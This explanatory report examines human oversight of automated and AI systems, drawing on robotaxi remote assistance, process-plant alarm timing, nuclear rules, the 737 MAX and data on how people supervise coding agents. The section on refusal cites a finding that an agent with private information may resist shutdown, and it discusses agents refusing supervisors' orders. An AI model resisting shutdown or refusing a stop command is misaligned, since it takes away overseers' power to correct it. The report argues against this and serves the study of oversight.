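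The guarantee weakens gradually as the human's and the agent's rewards diverge. If each side's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, and rewards are multiplied by γ for each step of delay, an agent that gains by not asking can make the human lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, the bound is 400κ. In one of the experiments an unsafe action loses 50 points, so a κ of 0.125 points would allow a loss that large.

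The shared reward does give a rough rule for when to ask. If p is the chance that the proposed action is unsafe and q the chance that the human would prevent the harm, then, ignoring later steps, asking pays when

p × q × λ > cost of asking + cost of overseeing.

In the same experiment, each penalty is 0.1 points and the human always prevents the harm, so the agent should ask whenever the risk exceeds 0.4%. If the human caught only half the errors, the threshold would double to 0.8%. Within the game, the agent should ask a poor supervisor less often because asking has no benefit when the supervisor misses the error. A real agent could also leave the plant as it is, an option the game does not include.

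#### What the experiments tested

The first experiment used a grid of squares on which an agent had learned an efficient route. Overman and Bayati then put lava across the route in three places. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know where the goal was, and could only pick a safe move at random. The agent and the human both learned by trial and error. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end both were intervening on 28.2% of steps, down from about half.

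The second used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as placing a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange with no amount specified. In situations marked as risky, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. In safe ones, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

A second language model played the human in this test, and the designers had specified that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe step. The result is good evidence that two programs can learn to coordinate asking and overseeing, but it can't show that a tired operator would notice the missing amount.

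The game is also further from human-on-the-loop control than its name suggests. Overman and Bayati rule out any override when the agent acts without asking, because they want to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily. The human is out of the loop for those actions. If the agent asks and the human chooses to trust it, the action still goes ahead, so even asking doesn't make the agent wait. In the plant, by contrast, an ask-first action stays blocked until somebody answers, and the operator can cancel a cut the agent has given notice of, even if the agent didn't ask about it.

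### Conflicting commands and refusal

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system on one of them displayed an instruction to climb, while the air traffic controller told its crew to descend. They obeyed the controller. The system on the other aircraft had already directed its crew to descend, and the two collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either source could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the automatic system when it conflicts with the controller.

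The order of precedence has to be in place before commands conflict. In the polymer plant, the trip overrides everyone in the control room. A stop command from any authorised operator comes next, then the shift supervisor's plan, then the agent's own choice. If two operators give different throughput targets, the program that holds the credentials can keep the current target and refer the disagreement to the supervisor. If it obeyed the latest command, the operators could reverse each other's changes without realising it.

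Whether the agent should refuse a bad instruction from its supervisor is a harder question. People do give bad instructions, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, and the person at the console may be an intruder with a stolen password. But a system that can refuse its supervisor can also do so when the supervisor is right. Overman and Bayati cite a study of agents with an off switch, which found that private information can lead even an agent with good aims to resist shutdown. An operator would find it hard to tell whether such an agent knows something they don't or is mistaken.

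Designers also cannot assume that an agent will recognise a dangerous order. Qin and colleagues cite an older benchmark of robot planners based on language models, in which the most cautious planner rejected only 10% of hazardous tasks. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason to enforce refusals through fixed limits that engineers can test in advance.

It is reasonable to let a system refuse an order to proceed, provided it reports the refusal and somebody can review it, but not an order to stop. If an agent running a plant wrongly refuses to raise throughput, the plant loses some production while a second person investigates. A wrongful refusal to stop is more serious because it removes the supervisor's power to intervene, which is the reason for having a supervisor. The system may still have some control over how it stops, since stopping a car on a railway crossing can be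 more dangerous than letting it clear the tracks first.

### The robotaxi and the school bus

Robotaxi companies design their driving software to make the final decision when remote staff offer information or suggest a path. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo describes the help as advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

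The Aurora letter was one of several replies to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven American companies about their remote staff. May Mobility added that its software can adjust or delay a suggestion as well as reject it. Tesla gives its staff more power than the other companies do. It said they can take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo mentioned a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, which nobody had used outside training. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the 2026 report by Markey's office, every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

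An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on that claim. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

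The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March 2026. Senator Markey's office suggests that the staff member may have lacked an American driving licence or seen an outdated picture. The licence concern applies mainly to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, whom the company requires to hold a local licence, and this person was in Michigan. An outdated picture is also an unlikely explanation unless the delay was far longer than usual. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and a picture that old would still have shown the bus stopped with its arms out.

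A car's ability to reject bad advice from remote staff depends more on the kind of question they are answering. Waymo states in its reply that the car refuses unsafe path suggestions, and that the company checks this with every software release. In its example, a car delays a suggested manoeuvre because it has its own evidence that a cyclist is about to enter the path. In Austin, the staff member supplied a fact that the car had requested because its own perception had left the matter unsettled. A car can hardly reject an answer as false when it lacks the information to answer the question itself. It is therefore least able to refuse wrong answers when it most depends on help, and a test limited to path suggestions would not reveal this problem.

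Better staff training might have prevented the wrong answer, but the car could also have treated the two possible answers differently. A wrong no could have led to a child's death, whereas a wrong yes would have kept the car waiting behind a parked bus for perhaps a minute. A designer could let one person's yes keep the car stopped, but require a second person's confirmation or a clear view of retracted stop arms before the car acts on a no.

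Waymo's wider defence, given by its chief safety officer when the NTSB opened its investigation, is that there had been no collisions in these events and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The five other drivers in Austin make the comparison plausible, but it doesn't show whether the car ignores bad advice, and the violations continued after Waymo changed its software.

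Waymo had said that its fix reached all affected cars by November 2025. On 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the known incidents happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It is unclear how many of them involved remote staff. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to say how often their staff intervene.

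The Austin school district had the clearest view of the danger, from cameras on its own buses, but no authority to suspend Waymo's service. It asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses were running, and Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News.

### What the rules require

Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each American robotaxi company largely sets its own. Other fields have official rules on human control, though these rules vary in how binding they are and none covers every element of governance.

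#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. The law specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

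These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity and water supply. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 14 does not apply directly to a robotaxi. The agent in the polymer plant is probably outside the high-risk list, since chemical production is not listed infrastructure.

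Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows a human to be in the loop or on it. It requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. This is also the only case in which the Act requires a system's log to identify the people who checked the result. In all other cases, oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The article doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene, how many systems one person may oversee, or whether a system may ever reject an instruction.

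#### US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

The AI Act excludes military systems. In the United States, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon under human-on-the-loop control, because the operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

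The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. The review is not required for some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption relies on the operator's supervision, but in a missile attack the operator may have only seconds to judge each target.

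The directive sets no general standard for an "appropriate" level of judgement or an "unacceptable" level of damage. This lets one policy cover very different weapons, but giving an operator a stop button and no time to use it might also satisfy the wording.

#### Guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, so this guidance comes closest to the polymer plant's case. The agencies advise plant owners to assign clear responsibility for AI systems, keep people involved in important decisions and provide fail-safe mechanisms for when the AI goes wrong.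 They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

The agencies prefer network designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent way back in. That suits a program that only advises, but the throughput agent has to send set-points back. Its owner would need a narrow, well-guarded return channel, such as the separate program that holds the credentials.

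The guidance is voluntary, and it lets the owner determine which decisions count as safety decisions. Disabling a trip clearly is one. Cutting throughput can be a commercial decision, but it becomes a safety decision when the flow drops low enough for the reactor to overheat, and the guidance gives no figure for that threshold.

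## When a supervisor can intervene in time

If an agent cuts a reactor's throughput, an operator with the authority to cancel the cut must do so before material in the reactor overheats. The EU AI Act does not specify this timing, so whoever designs the supervision must work out whether a person can act soon enough.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which regulations often confuse. Control takes effect before or during an action and can prevent a failure. Oversight detects failures, corrects them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. A spending limit on an agent's payment card is a form of control, as is requiring a person to approve each payment. An audit of the card statements at the end of the month is oversight.

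A supervisor on the loop exercises some oversight and some control. Manheim and Homewood class real-time monitoring as active oversight, but note that oversight can prevent harm only by triggering a control, such as a stop command. An operator who can watch a reactor's temperature rise but can't change it isn't on the loop.

Suppose the throughput agent makes a bad cut at 2 a.m., material begins to overheat at 2.40, and an engineer reads the agent's log at 8. The engineer can find the mistake, tighten the agent's limits and warn other plants that use the same software. But nobody could have stopped the agent during the night, so nobody was on the loop for that cut, however thorough the log is.

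A morning review can be early enough if the harm comes later. Banks, for example, sometimes discover a fraudulent payment after it has gone through and still reverse it. If the agent also prepares purchase orders overnight and the software sends them at noon, the engineer who reads them at 8 can delete a bad one. The engineer is then on the loop for the orders, but not for the changes in throughput.

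Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision for when no better one exists, which multiplies the share of actions it covers, the share of errors it detects and the share of those it can remedy. Suppose the engineer's log covers everything and the engineer spots 90% of the errors, but only 10% of those can still be put right by morning. The result is 9%, and reading the log more carefully could raise it to 10% at most. An operator who watches only half of the agent's actions live, notices 60% of the errors among them and stops 80% of those in time achieves 24%.

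### Four conditions for an effective supervisor

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to reduce a system's risks: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button with a broken wire gives a supervisor no causal power, nor does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections by default. The Austin school district had video of Waymo cars passing its buses but no way to stop the cars. A change in how people use a system can also remove causal power. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car designed on the assumption that someone inside can take over in heavy rain, a safeguard that is lost if the car is carrying only children.

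Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. The operators at Three Mile Island had the pump controls within reach, but their instruments misled them about the water level. With software, the system itself may be too hard for a supervisor to understand. Manheim and Homewood argue that watching a language model change a complex program in real time achieves little, because even the program's developers often can't tell what a change will affect. Automated tests are more useful in that case.

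A supervisor with self-control can decide on an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove this ability, as can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles. They don't require slow deliberation, so a worker who hits the stop button by reflex just before a robot injures a colleague still counts as self-controlled.

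Finally, the supervisor has to want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. An operator whose bonus depends on production volume may let a doubtful run continue. Holding supervisors accountable for their decisions usually helps, but Sterz and colleagues warn that supervisors who have to file a report every time they overrule the system may leave a wrong output alone to avoid justifying the change.

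Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. This helps explain what is wrong with Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the person blamed lacked the power or knowledge that would have made them responsible. People seem to sense the difference. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. The results describe only how people felt, so they don't show that a meaningful choice would prevent crashes.

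*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions. It accepts that a designer may be unable to stop a supervisor with bad intentions, though a more satisfying job could make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open in their conditions how much knowledge or power is enough, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing university admissions require different amounts. But they identify time pressure as a threat to both knowledge and power, and engineers can measure time, unlike good intentions. A person with a few seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it, and if the override is available for only a split second, they may not reach the button.

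### The time condition

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices within an adequate time. For a supervisor on the loop, the time is adequate if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + transmission delay < intervention window.

The intervention window runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. It closes before the harm occurs. If a reactor takes three minutes to respond to extra cooling, the operator must open the cooling valve at least three minutes before the temperature becomes dangerous.

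Transmission delay includes the time a measurement takes to reach the supervisor and the time a command takes to return. Inside a control room, both are negligible. For a rover on Mars, the round trip takes at least six minutes, so a supervisor on Earth can't prevent anything that happens within six minutes of its first sign.

In a hypothetical case, a reactor starts to overheat and the operator has 12 minutes to increase the cooling. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example.

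| Step | Normal conditions | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Diagnose the cause | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Decide what to do | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Carry it out | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 11 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Compared with the 12-minute window | 1 minute to spare | 4 minutes too late |

In the alarm flood, the operator has the same authority, controls and training as with a single alarm, and makes no mistake. Supervision fails only because the operator takes longer to work out which alarm points to the cause. Floods often accompany serious faults, so a test with a single alarm measures the operator's response in conditions where it usually matters less.

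A one-minute margin is also often too small, because response times vary. If total response time averages 11 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes and follows a bell curve, the operator will be late about one time in four. Reducing that to one time in a hundred would require a window of about 14.5 minutes. Even that may be too short, because real response times tend to include a few very long ones.

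A protective relay on a high-voltage line typically has only about a tenth of a second to act on a short circuit. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a light they are expecting, so no training or display can make a supervisor fast enough to intervene. Manheim and Homewood give the control of a car's fuel injection as another example of a process too fast for human oversight.

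Taking control can use up the time available to intervene. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) treats a late or incomplete transfer between machine and human as a major hazard of automation. It cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American power station, where operators did not complete the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The time allowed for a human takeover therefore has to include confirming that the transfer has worked.

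### Process safety time

Chemical engineers use the term process safety time for roughly the same thing as the intervention window. The international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants measures it from a failure to the hazardous event that would follow if the protection did nothing. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, begin their estimate at the alarm:

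process safety time = (hazardous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change.

They applied this to the design of a plant producing para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. In one scenario, a condenser loses its refrigerant and the gas leaving a compressor heats up. The normal temperature is 62 degrees, the alarm sounds at 80 and the compressor's limit is 120. The alarm guideline they followed recommends counting an alarm as a layer of protection only if the operator has at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond. The limit is 40 degrees above the alarm, so the operator would have at least 20 minutes only if the temperature rose by no more than 2 degrees a minute.

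Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates with a dynamic simulation because the rate of change is seldom constant. The available time was well below the recommended minimum in this scenario and in two others, one where pressure built up in a distillation column and one where the column's liquid level fell. An alarm could still be useful in all three, but the designers couldn't count it as protection.

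The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the operator as one component of a safety function, along with the sensor, the alarm and the valve. Its guidance, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, classifies an alarm meant to reduce the risk of a major accident by more than a factor of ten as part of a safety instrumented system, a category that also includes automatic trips. Alarms with a smaller safety role still need more documentation, training and testing than ordinary ones. The guidance doesn't specify how reliable an operator is, because estimating that requires a specialist.

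An operator can be worth including despite the delay. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a conference paper from a safety consultancy, notes that many companies hesitate to rely on operators because people make mistakes. But instruments fail too, and an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. This is a good argument where there is time for diagnosis, but in a two-minute window the operator in the example would barely have noticed the alarm, let alone worked out whether it was false.

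### The first half hour of a nuclear accident

Nuclear regulators give operators generous time to respond to a fault. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to cope without human help for about 30 minutes in the faults a plant must be designed to withstand. The reasoning is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), ONR's guide for inspectors, acknowledges that the 30-minute figure doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

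The operator of the 12-minute reactor is normally ready to act after nine minutes. If the reactor were in a nuclear plant, the 30-minute rule would prevent the safety analysis from counting on any action before minute 30. The action takes two minutes, so the analysis would treat it as complete at minute 32, and the window would have to be longer than that. In the alarm flood, the operator would be ready at minute 14, but the analysis would still use minute 32. The rule therefore leaves time for the flood's five-minute delay, which exceeds the reactor's original one-minute margin. The reactor's 12-minute window is also shorter than the 20 to 30 minutes recommended for safety alarms in chemical plants.

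Regulators count the 30 minutes from different starting points. ONR starts when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed, while the Western European regulators' association starts at the event that caused the fault. If the instruments take four minutes to alert anyone, the second method leaves operators only 26 minutes.

During this period, operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed. But this is also when they are most likely to be wrong, so the design should prevent them from switching off a safety system that is responding correctly, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

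ONR allows exceptions where there is little to diagnose. A crane driver may be able to respond to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop. If a plant's owner can't show that operators will manage a task in time, ONR expects a change to the plant or how it operates.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a time criterion from 1978 onwards. To decide how urgent the issue was, it assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. Under these assumptions, automating an action makes failure 100 times less likely early in an accident but only 10 times less likely later. The NRC called the uncertainties in its analysis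 very large. According to *Item B-17*, the NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had addressed the concern.

The American nuclear industry has a standard on the timing of operator actions. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* explains that the 1984 version set simple timing tests for early design, which determined which safety systems an operator could start and which needed automatic protection. The current version, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate and validate the time an action needs.

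Validation of operator response times can miss the difficult cases. In 1996 the owner of Salem Unit 2, a reactor in New Jersey, changed the procedure for switching the emergency cooling system to recirculated water. After a small leak, the operators would have 11.3 minutes to complete their steps. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that the owner lacked adequate evidence for this figure in the worst case, when a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so trials with operating crews left out the extra steps it would require. The owner's analysis also ignored mistakes that could slow the operators down.

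### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made a similar omission when it assessed MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System of the 737 MAX airliner. This software lowered the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. In line with official guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to a mistaken activation within about four seconds.

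False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved unexpectedly, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. Boeing had in effect tested how pilots diagnosed the problem without these other alarms. Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but proved incorrect. In 2020 a US congressional committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond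 in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic.

The Lion Air crew lacked knowledge they needed for a diagnosis because Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. A day earlier, a different crew on the same aircraft had stopped the stabiliser's movement by switching off its electric motor. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand, which is much harder at high speed. Their diagnosis was at least partly right, but by then they had lost the causal power to act on it.

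In assessing the MAX, Boeing took pilots into account by relying on them to correct the software's errors, but it overestimated how quickly they could do so. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, instead mentions the MAX accidents as an example of trusting technology without taking humans into account.

### When there is too little time

Better displays and training can reduce the time a supervisor needs, though rarely by enough to cut 16 minutes to 10. If the supervisor still can't act in time, the designer can slow the system, lengthen the window for intervention or automate the protective action. If none of these is possible, the system shouldn't be given the task.

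Akintoye and Harrow's formula shows how the first two differ. Slowing the system reduces the rate of change. If the compressor's temperature rose by 4 degrees a minute, the operator would have 10 minutes between the alarm and the limit, and halving the rate would give 20. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting supervisors reduce how fast a system produces outputs, which has the same effect in software. This is why the throughput agent can spread a cut over an hour.

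Designers can give a supervisor more time to intervene by making the warning come earlier or the harm come later. If the compressor's alarm sounded at 70 degrees instead of 80, the operator would have 25% more time, assuming the temperature rose at the same rate. But 70 is close to the normal temperature of 62, so there would be more false alarms. A larger tank of emergency cooling water would delay the harm, and an email program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it.

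Extra time for a supervisor to intervene helps only if it will actually be available. In 1995 the owner of the Prairie Island nuclear plant in Minnesota found that the plant's earthquake-resistant water intake could not supply enough cooling water when the river was low. The owner planned for operators to shut off less important uses of the water after an earthquake. It assumed they would have at least an hour to do so because a canal that was not designed to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for that long. The NRC took enforcement action.

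If the window is still too short, a machine has to take the protective action, as a relay or a reactor trip does. Under NRC guidance, "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection". Bye suggests that AI may be usable in a nuclear plant if the safety case rests on separate, conventional protection rather than on the AI. Boeing instead limited MCAS itself. Since the 737 MAX returned to service, MCAS has compared both sensors, activated only once per event and never moved the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column.

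Sometimes no reliable automatic protection exists either, perhaps because nobody can specify in advance what a harmful action looks like. Manheim and Homewood stress that meaningful supervision isn't always possible, and that whoever deploys a system must make the case that their supervision is sufficient. If the deployer can't, the system could still do related work that leaves time for checking. Bye notes that engineers who use AI to plan maintenance have longer to analyse its advice than control-room operators do, although a maintenance error can stay hidden until the plant needs the faulty part.

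Slowing an automated system removes the reason for having it in some cases, such as a relay or software that balances electrical load within milliseconds. Designers of these systems should automate the protection rather than slow the system down. Most AI agents, though, are useful because of the amount of work they do, and only a few of their steps are hard to reverse. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps a day, six of which are irreversible. Holding every step for ten minutes would add 50 hours of delay, while holding only the six would add one hour, or less if the agent does other work in the meantime.

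Some users will still lose out by waiting. A trading firm that holds each large order for ten minutes may miss the price it wanted, while a competitor that doesn't wait gets it. But if the firm can neither wait nor automate the protection, its profit depends on accepting losses that nobody can prevent, and it should count those losses when it calculates the value of speed. When no supervisor is on duty, a ten-minute hold would only postpone the harm, so the agent should wait for approval before an irreversible step.

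## How well people monitor, and how many systems one person can oversee

The operator of the overheating reactor took two minutes to detect the problem. That figure applies to an operator who is looking at the right screen and remembers what a reactor looks like when it is running normally. Automation makes both less likely, because faults become rare and the operator does little by hand. Employers also tend to give each supervisor more systems once each one needs less attention, so someone who copes easily on most days may be unable to keep up when many systems need help at once.

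### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate partly because they consider operators unreliable, but then leave those same operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

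Both jobs depend on practice that the automation has removed. Operators who control a process by hand learn to make a few well-timed adjustments, and they lose this skill if they don't use it. They also keep a mental picture of what the process is doing and where it is heading. An operator who checks the panel only when an alarm sounds has to build that picture under time pressure. Operators usually have to take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation demands.

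Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

Many operators in Bainbridge's day had learned their skills on manual plants, and their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

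Automation may still make a system safer overall. An aircraft with an excellent autopilot and out-of-practice pilots, for example, may crash less often than one that pilots fly by hand all day. Bainbridge's argument predicts that those pilots will do worse on the rare flights when the autopilot fails, but how much worse has to be measured.

### What experiments have measured

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. In this small group, Bainbridge's worry about skills fading without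 practice applied more to thinking than to hand skills.

Supervisors can lose track of a task within a single session, long before their skills fade. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions for car journeys with one of five levels of help from an expert system, from none to full automation. When the system failed and participants had to decide alone, those who had relied on full automation were slower than those who had worked manually. They knew the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to participants passively receiving answers instead of working through problems. Participants with intermediate help lost less understanding because they still had to make some of the choices.

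The task was artificial and nobody was in danger, but slower decisions would matter in the reactor example, where the operator has one minute to spare.

People also miss failures because they trust a system that has been reliable, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The problem disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task, so complacency seems to depend on having other tasks, as most supervisors do.

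Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked automation by degree, which rises when software takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage. With more automation, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the software went beyond analysing information to selecting the action. In the polymer plant, software would cross this boundary if it chose the remedy as well as reducing several hundred readings to five alarms.

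Most experiments of this kind use short tasks and participants with brief training. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator and didn't find it. Trained crews can rely on colleagues and written procedures, so the laboratory results are a better guide to a person who supervises alone, with little training, than to a control-room team.

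### The crash in Tempe

The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was supervising one vehicle, alone, on a circuit she had driven many times.

According to the NTSB's final report in 2019, the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before the impact, so the driver had to notice the danger herself. The driver had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip, and she looked back at the road about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

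The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, overseen its drivers poorly and lacked adequate measures against complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera faced the driver, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight of vehicle testing.

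The Uber crash shows that a supervisor with authority and working brakes isn't enough if nobody checks that the supervisor is watching. Uber later put a second person back in each car and added real-time monitoring of the driver's attention. A single crash can't establish how often safety drivers stop paying attention.

### People who supervise AI agents

A great many people now supervise coding agents, usually on top of their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so more than 40% of the time.

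Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, with a median of about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. In this report's terms, that would be a move from in the loop to on the loop.

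That is plausible, but it doesn't show that users caught the agent's errors. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself classified the interruptions. If the same proportions held for experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Nobody counted how many turns contained an error. If 4% of turns did, users may have caught most of the errors, but if 30% did, they caught a tenth at best.

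Interruptions could also rise without any improvement in vigilance. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users can stop a bad action by refusing to approve it, so they have less need to interrupt. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it.

A later experiment did count the errors, because the researchers planted them. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the agent in an environment set up for the study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

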